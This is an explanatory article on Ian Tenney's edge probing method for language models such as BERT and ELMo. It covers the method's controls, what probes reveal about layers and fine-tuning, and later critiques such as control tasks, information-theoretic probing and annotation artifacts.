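# Ian Tenney on what probing classifiers can and cannot show about language models

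## Ian Tenney and the edge probing method

Ian Tenney is a Staff Research Scientist on Google DeepMind's People + AI Research team, according to Tenney's homepage. Tenney works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks and why they produce the outputs they do. The research questions on Tenney's project page are what language models learn about language and the world, how that information is organised inside them, and how they use it when they classify a text or answer a question. The homepage lists a study of where BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, holds different kinds of linguistic information, as well as LIT, a browser tool for examining how models behave. Tenney has degrees in physics and computer science from Stanford, once worked on ultrafast molecular and optical physics, and has taught a course on natural language processing at UC Berkeley.

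Nearly all of Tenney's published positions appear in papers with several authors, so they can't be attributed to Tenney alone. The 2019 paper that introduced edge probing has eleven authors. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, May 2026), a position paper, has twelve, including Tenney. It argues that interpretability research should be judged partly by the decisions it makes possible, and that researchers should test an explanation by changing the part of the model it points to and seeing whether the predicted effect follows.

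Edge probing came out of a 2018 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University that originally aimed to build better vectors for whole sentences. When Potts and Alic (2022), in *Podcast episode*, asked co-author Ellie Pavlick where the idea came from, she called Tenney "a driving force". She and Tenney had to evaluate what the workshop built, and Tenney proposed going systematically through the annotated datasets that linguists and engineers had already made.

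### Encoders, probes and what a probe can recover

An encoder, such as ELMo or BERT (both from 2018), is a network that turns each word of a text into a vector, or list of numbers, that depends on the surrounding words. It gives "bank" one vector in a sentence about rivers and a different one in a sentence about loans, whereas older word vectors were the same in every sentence.

People can't interpret such a vector by reading it, so researchers train a probing classifier, or probe. This is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the encoder's vectors while the encoder stays fixed. If the probe does well on new sentences, the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the vectors. This does not establish that the information is used, meaning that it affects the model's own output.

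*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 studies of syntax in language models, uses "Many girls insulted themselves" to illustrate a behavioural test, which judges a model by its outputs on chosen inputs. The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to "themselves" and "herself". A higher probability for "themselves" shows that the model gets the pronoun right, but not how. A researcher could then use a probe to check whether the vector for "girls" encodes the plural. If it does, the next step could be an intervention, which changes the model's internals. Here, the researcher would alter the vector so that the probe classifies "girls" as singular, then check whether the model now prefers "herself". If it does, the model was using that information. If it doesn't, the vector may encode the plural without affecting the choice of pronoun.

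Pavlick gave Potts and Alic a similar case, in which a model's vectors mark a word as a noun but the model's prediction depends on the word's capital letter. Graichen and colleagues also warn that decoding a feature does not show that the model relies on it, and by their count, only 19% of studies use interventions. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) found, across 32 models, that the syntax that probes recovered from a model did not predict how well it handled syntax in behavioural tests.

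### How edge probing works

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, asked what encoders like ELMo and BERT had that older word vectors lacked. Their method starts from an annotated sentence, such as "I eat strawberry ice cream". The annotation marks two spans, "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and labels the relation between them. Here the ice cream is the thing eaten, which linguists write as argument A1 of the verb. The two spans and their label make one "edge", as in a graph whose lines connect pieces of the sentence. Some edges have only one span, such as a name labelled "organisation".

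First the encoder processes the whole sentence and produces a vector for each of the five words. Its weights stay frozen, so it cannot learn the task. (BERT has many layers, each with its own vector for every word. The best-scoring version of the method adds these up, with a weight for each layer that is learned along with the probe.)

The probe then receives only the vectors inside the two spans. It gets the vectors for "eat", "strawberry", "ice" and "cream", but not "I". This restriction is central to the design because a word's role usually depends on the rest of the sentence. If the probe needs a fact from outside the spans, the encoder must already have put it into the vectors inside them. When a test uses a single vector for a whole sentence, it is unclear where in the sentence the information came from.

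Spans differ in length, so the next step is pooling, which boils each span down to one vector. The probe shrinks every word's vector to 256 numbers, $e_i$, using separate settings for the first and second span. It computes a score for each word, converts the scores into weights $a_i$ that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_{i \in \text{span}} a_i e_i$$

For "strawberry ice cream" the sum runs over three words, and training might teach the probe to put most of the weight on "cream".

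Finally, the probe joins the two span vectors and passes them through a small two-layer network, which gives each possible label its own probability. The semantic role task has 66 labels, and the right answer here is yes to A1 and no to all the others. Because the probe scores each label separately, the same design also works when several labels apply at once. Tenney and colleagues deliberately limited the probe's power so that a high score would reflect the vectors and not the probe's ability to work out the task. Later critics of probing have questioned this safeguard.

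The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100. It combines precision (the share of the probe's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that the probe finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Plain accuracy would overstate the probe's performance, since a probe that predicted "no" for all 66 labels would be right about nearly all of them. The probe only labels spans it is given, so these scores are not comparable with those of a full parser.

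The suite has eight tasks, two of which use two datasets each. The table gives the F1 scores that Tenney and colleagues reported for ELMo and for BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT. "Words only" is the lexical baseline, the score a probe reaches using word vectors that contain no contextual information.

| Task | What the probe must label | ELMo: words only | ELMo: full | BERT-large: words only | BERT-large: full |
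|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Noun, verb and so on | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | Grammatical relation between two words | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | Person, organisation and so on | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | 74.1 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | Whether two phrases mean the same thing or person | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
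| Coreference (Winograd) | The same, for pronouns that grammar leaves ambiguous | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | Properties of a participant, such as awareness | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | The same, on other text | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Relations | Real-world link, such as cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |
| Average | | 75.4 | 84.4 | 75.2 | 87.3 |

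The paper also covers GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, and CoVe, an encoder trained on translation. GPT scored about the same as ELMo, and CoVe scored noticeably lower than both. Researchers still use the suite. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same eight tasks to test whether adding explicit grammatical structure to a model's vectors improves them, and reports that a simple network without that structure did better.

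### The controls

An average of 87.3 is hard to interpret by itself, because a probe can learn to guess some labels from the words alone. Anyone who saw only "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" could guess which one is the food, and a probe can learn to do the same. The lexical baseline measures this effect by applying the same probe to vectors from before the encoder has mixed in any context. For BERT-large the baseline averages 75.2, so most of the 87.3 is available from the words alone, and context adds about 12 points. For names the baseline scores 91.8 out of the full 96.5, so context adds less than 5 points.

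The added points might still not come from training. Even a network with random weights mixes the vectors of neighbouring words, and a probe may be able to extract useful information from the result. To test this, Tenney and colleagues built a copy of ELMo with the same architecture and the same word vectors at the bottom, but replaced all the learned weights above them with random matrices. The random copy beat the lexical baseline, but the trained weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's gain, which rules out architecture as the main explanation.

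Another possibility is that the encoder supplies only very local information, such as the presence of "the" before a noun. To measure this, the authors went back to the context-free word vectors and let the probe look at one neighbouring word on each side. This closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, and two words on each side closed 79%. So the control rules out local context as the whole explanation, but only just over a fifth of the average gain is left for anything further away. (The 72% doesn't conflict with the 70% from the random copy. Much of what ELMo learned in training may well have been how to make use of the next word along.)

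These averages combine tasks with different results. For labelling phrases, probes given two neighbours on each side did as well as ELMo. For coreference and proto-roles, the neighbours helped less, and ELMo's additional gain came largely from words further away. When the authors sorted the grammatical relations by the distance between the two words, ELMo's score fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and words eight positions further apart, while the scores of the random copy and the probes with neighbours fell rapidly. This is fairly good evidence that ELMo's vectors carry some long-range information. The authors ran these two controls only on ELMo, so neither percentage can be assumed to apply to BERT.

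They also checked whether GPT was at a disadvantage because it was trained on novels, while the test sentences came mostly from news and the web. Retraining GPT on the text used to train ELMo, which was mostly news, raised its average score by just 0.15 points.

### Syntax and meaning

The main finding was that context helped more with syntax than with meaning. ELMo gained 15.4 points over its lexical baseline on phrases and 13.6 on grammatical relations, but 4.7 and 1.0 on the two proto-role datasets and nothing on the Winograd pronouns. Semantic roles showed the same pattern. ELMo gained 19.0 points on core roles, such as the doer of an action, which follow the grammar closely, but 8.8 on roles like purpose and cause, although the lexical baseline was about the same for both.

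Some of the small gains came on tasks where the baseline was already high. For parts of speech and names, context added few points but removed 66% and 44% of the remaining error. A high baseline doesn't explain the small gains on the two proto-role datasets, where ELMo removed 24% and 6% of the remaining error, compared with about 69% for grammatical relations.

Relation classification is an exception to this pattern. The task is supposed to require reasoning about meaning, yet ELMo gained 22.1 points on it, more than on any other task. Tenney and his colleagues attribute this partly to the poor lexical baseline, which scored between 51 and 58 depending on the encoder, and partly to the fact that a key word elsewhere in the sentence often reveals the relation. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", that word is "caused", but the lexical baseline cannot use it because it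 lies outside the two spans, "burst" and "pressure". To test this explanation, they gave the baseline a bag of words, an unordered list of the words in the sentence. This addition captured more than 70% of ELMo's gain, but far less on most other tasks. The gain on relation classification therefore seems to come mostly from keyword spotting, and it is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors carry much information about meaning.

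The contrast between syntax and meaning fits BERT-large less well than ELMo. BERT-large's gain on OntoNotes coreference, 15.7 points, is slightly larger than its gain on grammatical relations, 15.2, and Tenney and his co-authors used coreference as an example of a semantic task in their conclusion. They noted how much BERT had improved on coreference and suggested that deeper models might go further on difficult semantic tasks. The Winograd score of 61.4 also supports this, but only weakly, because its margin of error is about 6 points either way. In BERT-large, the contrast appears mainly in the proto-roles.

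Later behavioural tests have found a similar contrast. Graichen and colleagues gathered English test results in which the typical model scored above 85% on every kind of grammatical agreement, but below 75% on several phenomena where syntax and meaning interact, such as quantifiers and what a pronoun can refer to. Their database closed in July 2025, and 58% of all the results in it come from BERT and its variants, so it is better evidence about the generation of models that Tenney and colleagues probed than about the strongest models of late 2026.

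## What a probe shows: information that is present, not how it is used

The scores in the edge probing paper apply to each encoder as a whole, because the best-scoring probes could use all of its layers. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked which layers the information comes from. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, has 12 layers, each of which transforms the vectors from the layer below.

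The title refers to the way language software used to work. One program tagged each word's part of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom, and linked phrases that refer to the same thing. Nobody built these stages into BERT, which learned mainly by filling in missing words. The paper examines whether BERT had learned such abstractions anyway, or had only learned which words tend to occur together.

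### Where BERT's layers hold linguistic information

One of their two measures comes from the weights that the probe learns for adding up the layers, written $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ for layer $\ell$ and task $\tau$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and a large one suggests that the layer holds information useful for the task. The mixing-weight centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

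$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

Here layer 0 is the context-free word vectors and $L$ is the top layer. A probe that put half its weight on layer 2 and half on layer 4 would have a centre of gravity of 3.

These weights all belong to one finished probe, so they don't show how early in the network a label becomes recoverable. To find that out, the authors trained a series of probes for each task. The probe for layer $\ell$ sees that layer and every layer below it. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is then the difference between two neighbouring F1 scores:

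$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)})$$

The expected layer is the average layer number again, but this time each layer counts in proportion to its gain:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

The following numbers are invented. They describe two tasks on an encoder with only four layers.

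| Layers the probe sees | Task A: F1 | Task A: gain | Task B: F1 | Task B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 70 | | 60 | |
| 0 to 1 | 80 | 10 | 62 | 2 |
| 0 to 2 | 86 | 6 | 66 | 4 |
| 0 to 3 | 89 | 3 | 74 | 8 |
| 0 to 4 | 90 | 1 | 80 | 6 |

For task A the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×6 + 3×3 + 4×1) / 20 = 1.75. For task B it is (1×2 + 2×4 + 3×8 + 4×6) / 20 = 2.9, so the encoder makes the labels of task A recoverable earlier. The result does not depend on the 70 points that task A scores from the words alone or the 10 points that no probe reaches. The expected layer can mislead, as any average can. If a task gained 10 points at layer 1, 10 at layer 4 and none at layers 2 and 3, its expected layer would still be 2.5.

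On the real tasks, Tenney and colleagues found the order of the old pipeline. Part-of-speech information came lowest in the network, followed by parsing, names, semantic roles and finally coreference. (Later researchers disputed this order, among them Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, who found the evidence for it inconclusive.)

The order is an average over a whole dataset, and individual sentences can depart from it. Tenney and his co-authors traced the probes' answers layer by layer for "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat badly" and Toronto is a team. In the average order, names come before semantic roles. In this sentence, by layers 2 to 3, the probe for semantic roles had settled on Toronto as the thing acted on, while the probe for names first labelled Toronto a place and changed to "organisation"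 only over layers 3 to 7. Another sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is a broadcaster. The probes first labelled "today" a common noun and a date. The part-of-speech label changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, the name label changed to organisation in layers 4 to 5, and the role of doer became a candidate from layer 6.

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" describes such cases as BERT revising low-level decisions on the basis of higher-level information. The probes support the claim about timing, but they can't establish that the higher-level information caused the revision, since one label can change after another without being changed by it. To test that, a researcher would have to alter the vectors so that they no longer encoded Toronto as the thing beaten, and then see whether the name label still moved from place to organisation.

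### The limits the authors stated

The clearest early statement of Tenney's position on probing is a short paragraph on limitations in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. It makes three points, some of which have held up better than others.

The most easily remedied limitation is that the study covers one encoder, BERT, and other models may organise information differently. Even "BERT" usually means one set of trained weights. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the text, so a second run produces a different model. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, including Tenney and Pavlick, distinguished the artifact (one trained model) from the procedure that produced it, and pointed out that most published findings about BERT concern the artifact. They trained BERT-base 25 times, varying only the starting weights and the order of the text, and released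 all 25 models. For each of five runs, they also released 28 snapshots taken during training.

Sellam and colleagues supplied a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, with the models. It draws 25 models at random from the 25, allowing repeats, draws test examples in the same way, and computes the average score. After many such draws, the spread of the averages shows how much a result depends on the particular models and sentences. The MultiBERTs paper cites edge probing and lists whether BERT encodes syntax among the questions researchers could re-examine this way, but its own case study was about gender bias. Researchers can use MultiBERTs to check whether a layer order is an accident of one training run, but not whether it holds for other kinds of model, because all 25 models share one architecture and one body of training text.

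A failed probe also does not prove that the information is absent. The probe is a small network trained on a limited number of labelled examples, and the encoder may store a property in a form that such a network can't extract. For example, context added nothing to the probe's score when ELMo was tested on the Winograd pronouns. This is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors lack the relevant information, particularly because that dataset is so small.

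The paragraph also includes a warning that a successful probe does not show how the model uses the information the probe found. This limitation is harder to remedy with more models or better probes, because researchers train the probe to find a label, and that training does not depend on what BERT's later layers do with the same vectors. The warning also applies to the layer order, which is the order in which probes can recover the labels and need not match the order of any steps that BERT carries out.

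The authors recommend combining probing with behavioural studies. They don't mention interventions, which Tenney later endorsed as a co-author of the 2026 position paper by Orgad and colleagues. The difference matters because a behavioural test is more informative when the model fails than when it succeeds. If a probe can recover the subject of a sentence, but the model's answers don't depend on which noun is the subject, then the model isn't using the information properly on those examples. If the model answers correctly, it may have done so without using that information.

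### The word-overlap tests

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had run a behavioural test of this kind in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). (McCoy and Pavlick also co-wrote the edge probing paper.) They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by following a crude rule of answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

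To tell these apart, they generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. Word-overlap rules give the wrong answer on half of them. For example, "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer saw the doctor". They then fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, a standard collection of about 400,000 inference examples, and tested it on the new pairs.

BERT scored about 84% on MNLI's own test set but 0% on pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer, where the subject and object are swapped. It scored 39% on some other pairs that break the rule, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with "The actor saw the doctor", which is still below the 50% that guessing would give. Ordinary people recruited online got 77% of the rule-breaking pairs right, and about the same share of the pairs that fit the rule, so human readers don't seem to follow it.

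Training on MNLI does little to teach a model anything better than the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit the rule and 261 that contradict it, and about half of the 261 contain "not" or a similar word, which a model can use as a different shortcut. When they added 30,000 training pairs built like the test pairs, BERT did very well on the test, though it may have done so partly by memorising templates. In a follow-up that withheld certain types of pair from training, BERT handled some of the withheld types and scored 0% on others.

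McCoy and his co-authors concluded that BERT probably had the information about subjects and objects all along, and that MNLI had not made clear how that information bears on inference. Part of their evidence was that BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling the subject from the object. But those tests used BERT before fine-tuning. They thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on MNLI, which is far smaller than the text BERT was first trained on, had changed what BERT could represent, but they did not test this assumption.

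### What survives fine-tuning

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi, Pavlick and Tenney tested whether fine-tuning erases linguistic information. Erasure alone would explain why the resulting models fall back on shortcuts, but if the information survives, there must be another explanation.

They fine-tuned BERT-base separately on MNLI, SQuAD (answering questions by marking a passage of Wikipedia text) and dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between words). Then they froze each model and ran the edge probing suite on it. The table gives the F1 scores for these models and for two baselines, the words alone and a BERT with random weights.

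| Probing task | Original BERT | Words only | Random weights | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | 88.54 | 83.92 | 97.36 | 96.01 | 97.31 |
| Constituents | 84.35 | 60.22 | 71.47 | 82.17 | 84.43 | 88.70 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | 79.88 | 77.26 | 94.94 | 92.96 | 95.63 |
| Entities | 96.19 | 89.63 | 86.22 | 95.85 | 95.23 | 95.57 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | 79.30 | 77.83 | 92.51 | 89.97 | 92.37 |
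| Coreference | 95.72 | 89.90 | 89.57 | 95.23 | 94.88 | 94.50 |
| Proto-roles | 84.61 | 78.05 | 72.40 | 83.94 | 84.21 | 83.44 |
| Relations | 79.50 | 58.82 | 38.97 | 78.75 | 79.13 | 76.97 |

Training on MNLI lowered the dependency score by 0.51 points, whereas the lexical baseline is 15.57 points lower, so about 97% of what context adds on that task remained. Semantic roles, which record who did what to whom, are the closest match to the swapped sentences, and that score fell by only 0.36 points. The random-weights column extends to BERT a control that the edge probing paper had run only on ELMo. A randomly initialised BERT did worse than the lexical baseline on seven of the eight tasks, so architecture alone does not explain BERT's scores.

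Merchant and colleagues describe all the changes as small and comparable to random variation, which they put at 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs and 1.0 between pretraining runs. That description fits the MNLI model, apart from its drop of 2.18 points on constituents. It understates the change in the SQuAD model, which lost 2.90 points on semantic roles, about a fifth of what context adds on that task. Still, most of the information survived in every case.

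A different kind of probe gave a similar result. It tests whether a linear transformation of the vectors can make the distance between two words match the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Its scores dropped slightly after MNLI and SQuAD training, mainly in the last layer.

From these results and the word-overlap tests, the authors concluded that "perhaps the linguistic features are not always incorporated into final predictions". Their probes show that the information was available in the fine-tuned model, and McCoy's tests show such a model answering as if it were not. The "perhaps" is appropriate because nobody had tested both things on the same sentences or traced a wrong answer back to the vectors. Information can also be present without affecting the prediction because the MNLI model predicts from a single vector, that of a special marker at the start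 of the input, while the probes read the vectors of the words themselves. The information about subjects and objects in the word vectors may never reach the marker's vector.

### Similarity analysis, freezing and truncation

A probe tests for one property, so it can miss most of what fine-tuning does to a model. Merchant and colleagues therefore also used representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience that compares two sets of vectors without any labels. They passed the same text through the original and the fine-tuned BERT and picked 5,000 word tokens at random. Within each model, they computed the similarity between every pair of token vectors. The score is the correlation between the two models' similarities. A score close to 1 means that tokens with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other.

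Nearly all the change was in the upper layers. For MNLI, even the second-to-last layer scored 0.84. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

The vectors also changed much more on text from the fine-tuning task than on ordinary Wikipedia sentences. This weakens the probing result somewhat, because the edge probing sentences come from datasets other than MNLI and SQuAD. The probes therefore tested the models on the sort of text where fine-tuning had changed them least. They might have found a greater loss of syntactic information on MNLI's own sentence pairs.

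The authors point out that similarity scores can't show whether a change matters to the model's performance, so they added two ablations, experiments that disable or remove part of a model. In partial freezing, they fine-tuned only the upper layers and kept the lower ones fixed. MNLI accuracy held up until the freeze reached the last two layers, while SQuAD performance fell once three or fewer layers were free to change. In truncation, they removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest. Three layers were enough for a comparable score on MNLI and five on SQuAD, while parsing needed more. The authors infer that most MNLI examples need only shallow processing, which is consistent with a model that relies on word overlap.

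These experiments change the model and measure the effect on its output, so they come closer to testing use than probing does. But they act on whole layers, and each layer holds many kinds of information. If BERT keeps its MNLI accuracy with only three layers, those layers may still contain the difference between subject and object, but a researcher couldn't tell from the accuracy whether the model uses it, because so few MNLI examples depend on it. Freezing is even less specific, since it removes no information and only limits which weights can adapt. To find out whether the model uses the subject of a sentence, a researcher would need to intervene on that feature alone and test the model on pairs like the doctor and the lawyer.

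### Pavlick on representing and using a feature

Pavlick, who co-wrote all of the studies above except Niu's, gave a talk in November 2020 on the distinction between representing a feature and using it. The talk, *You can lead a horse to water* (Pavlick, 2020), described two bodies of work that seem to contradict each other. Probing studies find that language models contain rich information about linguistic structure, but tests with specially chosen sentences find that the models consistently fail to use it.

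The fine-tuning study had left the reason open, and Pavlick proposed that features differ in how accessible they are to the model after pretraining. On this view, even when two features can both be decoded, fine-tuning tends to pick up the one that is easier to extract. Word overlap would be an obvious candidate for the easier feature. Pavlick also argued that the models had not forgotten the features, which agrees with the probe scores above, and that a shortage of training data was not the whole explanation. That last point is a change of emphasis from her 2019 paper with McCoy, which had attributed the problem mainly to MNLI.

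Probing is more useful for measuring how accessible a feature is than for deciding whether it is present. Pavlick proposed quantifying accessibility by applying information theory to probes. Measures of this kind typically account for how much a probe has to learn before it can recover a feature, as well as how well it eventually performs. A researcher could then try to predict which features a model will come to rely on, but would still need a separate test to show that the prediction was right.

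Models newer than BERT also show a gap between what probes recover and what models do. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) builds on edge probing to study how language models handle analogies, and compares what probes recover with how the same models perform when prompted. For complex analogies, prompting did not always elicit information that the probes could decode. However, prompting is a behavioural test, and a model that answers one prompt poorly might have produced the information in response to another.

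## Objections to probing and the evidence on each

When what a probe recovers doesn't match what the model does, the probe may have learned the task itself, with little help from the encoder. Tenney and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting the probe's power. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to check whether such limits work.

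### Does the score reflect the model or the probe?

A control task is a labelling task with random answers. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. No encoder could have learned these tags from text. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising that word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and a low value means the probe is good at memorising.

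They built a similar control for a parsing task, in which the probe picks out each word's grammatical parent. In the control version, each word follows one of three rules chosen at random: point to itself, the first word or the last word. The table gives accuracies for probes on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Parent | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
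| Linear (bilinear for parents) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The large hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by over 20 points on random ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably do so. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did restrain the tagging probe, with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags.

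Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe tags slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut.

The objection that a probe can memorise words applies to edge probing, whose probe also has a hidden layer. It counts against treating BERT-large's score of 96.9 on parts of speech as a measure of what BERT encodes. It is a much weaker objection to BERT-large's 8.8-point gain over the lexical baseline, because the baseline's probe could memorise words too.

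Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took nearly the opposite view, that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. They define probing as estimating mutual information, meaning how much a vector $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers cannot calculate the second quantity directly, so they use the probe's average uncertainty, $H_q$, instead. An imperfect probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary, so it understates the information in the vectors. For English parts of speech, $H(T)$ was 3.61 bits and the probe on a multilingual BERT left 0.23, so the vectors contain at least about 3.38 bits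 of information about the labels. A weaker probe would make this estimate worse. On this view, learning the task and finding the information are the same thing, because no probe can predict labels from vectors that contain nothing about them. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when learning words is part of learning a language.

Their argument implies that a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT, an odd consequence that they accept. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its vectors. The vectors of a whole sentence therefore hold exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but they do not define ease of extraction themselves.

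The concession that BERT cannot add information supports much of Hewitt and Liang's argument. If so, BERT's contribution must be to make information easier to use, and a probe of unlimited power would be a poor test of that.

Pimentel and colleagues also found that context added little, but they measured the gain against all the uncertainty in the task, most of which the words alone remove. On grammatical relations in English, fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45. The difference is 12% of the total but over half of what fastText left, which agrees with the edge probing results. Their finding on parts of speech is less favourable to context, since BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages.

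The two camps differ less in practice than they seem to. Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own baseline, the control function, which removes the context from a vector before probing it. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that control tasks and control functions are equivalent as ways of choosing a probe, and found that their choices largely agreed. Control tasks can still mislead, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) illustrates. Its probe, which prompts a language model, scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite.

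Researchers were still using control tasks in November 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes might only have detected how far along a chain of reasoning a vector came from, so the control shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

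### Repeated items in the test data

Critics of probing often pointed out that encoders with random weights sometimes score nearly as well as trained ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, traced much of this to the data. They examined 17 datasets, including those of Tenney and colleagues, and found that many test items also appear in the training data. If "Google" is always labelled an organisation in the training data, a probe can label it correctly in the test without learning anything from its context.

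They removed the items that a probe could answer by remembering a single label from training, and compared BERT-base with a randomly initialised copy on the rest. These are the results for a probe with one hidden layer:

| Dataset | Items removed (%) | BERT | Random copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 98.1 | 83.0 | 28.0 |
| Entities (OntoNotes) | 70.5 | 84.6 | 38.5 |
| Constituents | 45.0 | 70.6 | 49.0 |
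| Semantic roles | 32.1 | 80.3 | 51.1 |
| Winograd pronouns | 29.0 | 59.9 | 49.7 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 7.2 | 77.9 | 72.1 |
| Relations | 3.4 | 65.0 | 26.0 |

In 11 of the 17 datasets, removing the repeated items hurt the random encoders more than the trained ones. With a linear probe on the OntoNotes parts of speech, BERT lost 15% of its accuracy and the random copy lost 72%. So Hewitt and Liang were right that probes memorise, but probes do this mostly when the encoder provides little other useful information. This is good evidence for edge probing's central finding that training puts linguistic information into the vectors. The repeated items probably also raised the lexical baselines of 2019, which would have made context look less useful than it is.

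The evidence is weaker for some tasks. With a linear probe, BERT did no better than its random copy on the Winograd pronouns (48.4 against 49.7). The part-of-speech comparison depends on the 2% of items left after filtering, which are bound to be unusual. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also tested only the top layer of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a similar model.

### Categories the probe was never taught

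Even with clean data, a probe that has seen thousands of labelled examples may succeed by combining faint clues. Tenney's own response to this problem was to withhold most of the labels. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, introduced latent subclass learning, in which the probe learns only a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase is a named entity. It has to reach its answer through a set of $N$ unnamed classes (32 in their experiments):

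$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i x}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the vector for the phrase, $W_i x$ is its score for class $i$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. If $S$ is the sum, the probability is $S/(1+S)$. Suppose there are three classes and a phrase scores 3, −2 and −2. The sum is about 20.4, so the probability of "yes" is 0.95, and the phrase goes into the first class because its score there is highest. A phrase scoring −2, 3 and −2 would get the same probability but go into the second class. The training labels are the same for both phrases, so any sorting into classes must come from the vectors.

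Without constraints, the probe might put everything into one class, so Michael and his co-authors added two penalties, one for using too few classes overall and one for spreading a single phrase over several. They also used the smallest hidden layer that kept at least 97% of the best accuracy, following Hewitt and Liang's advice.

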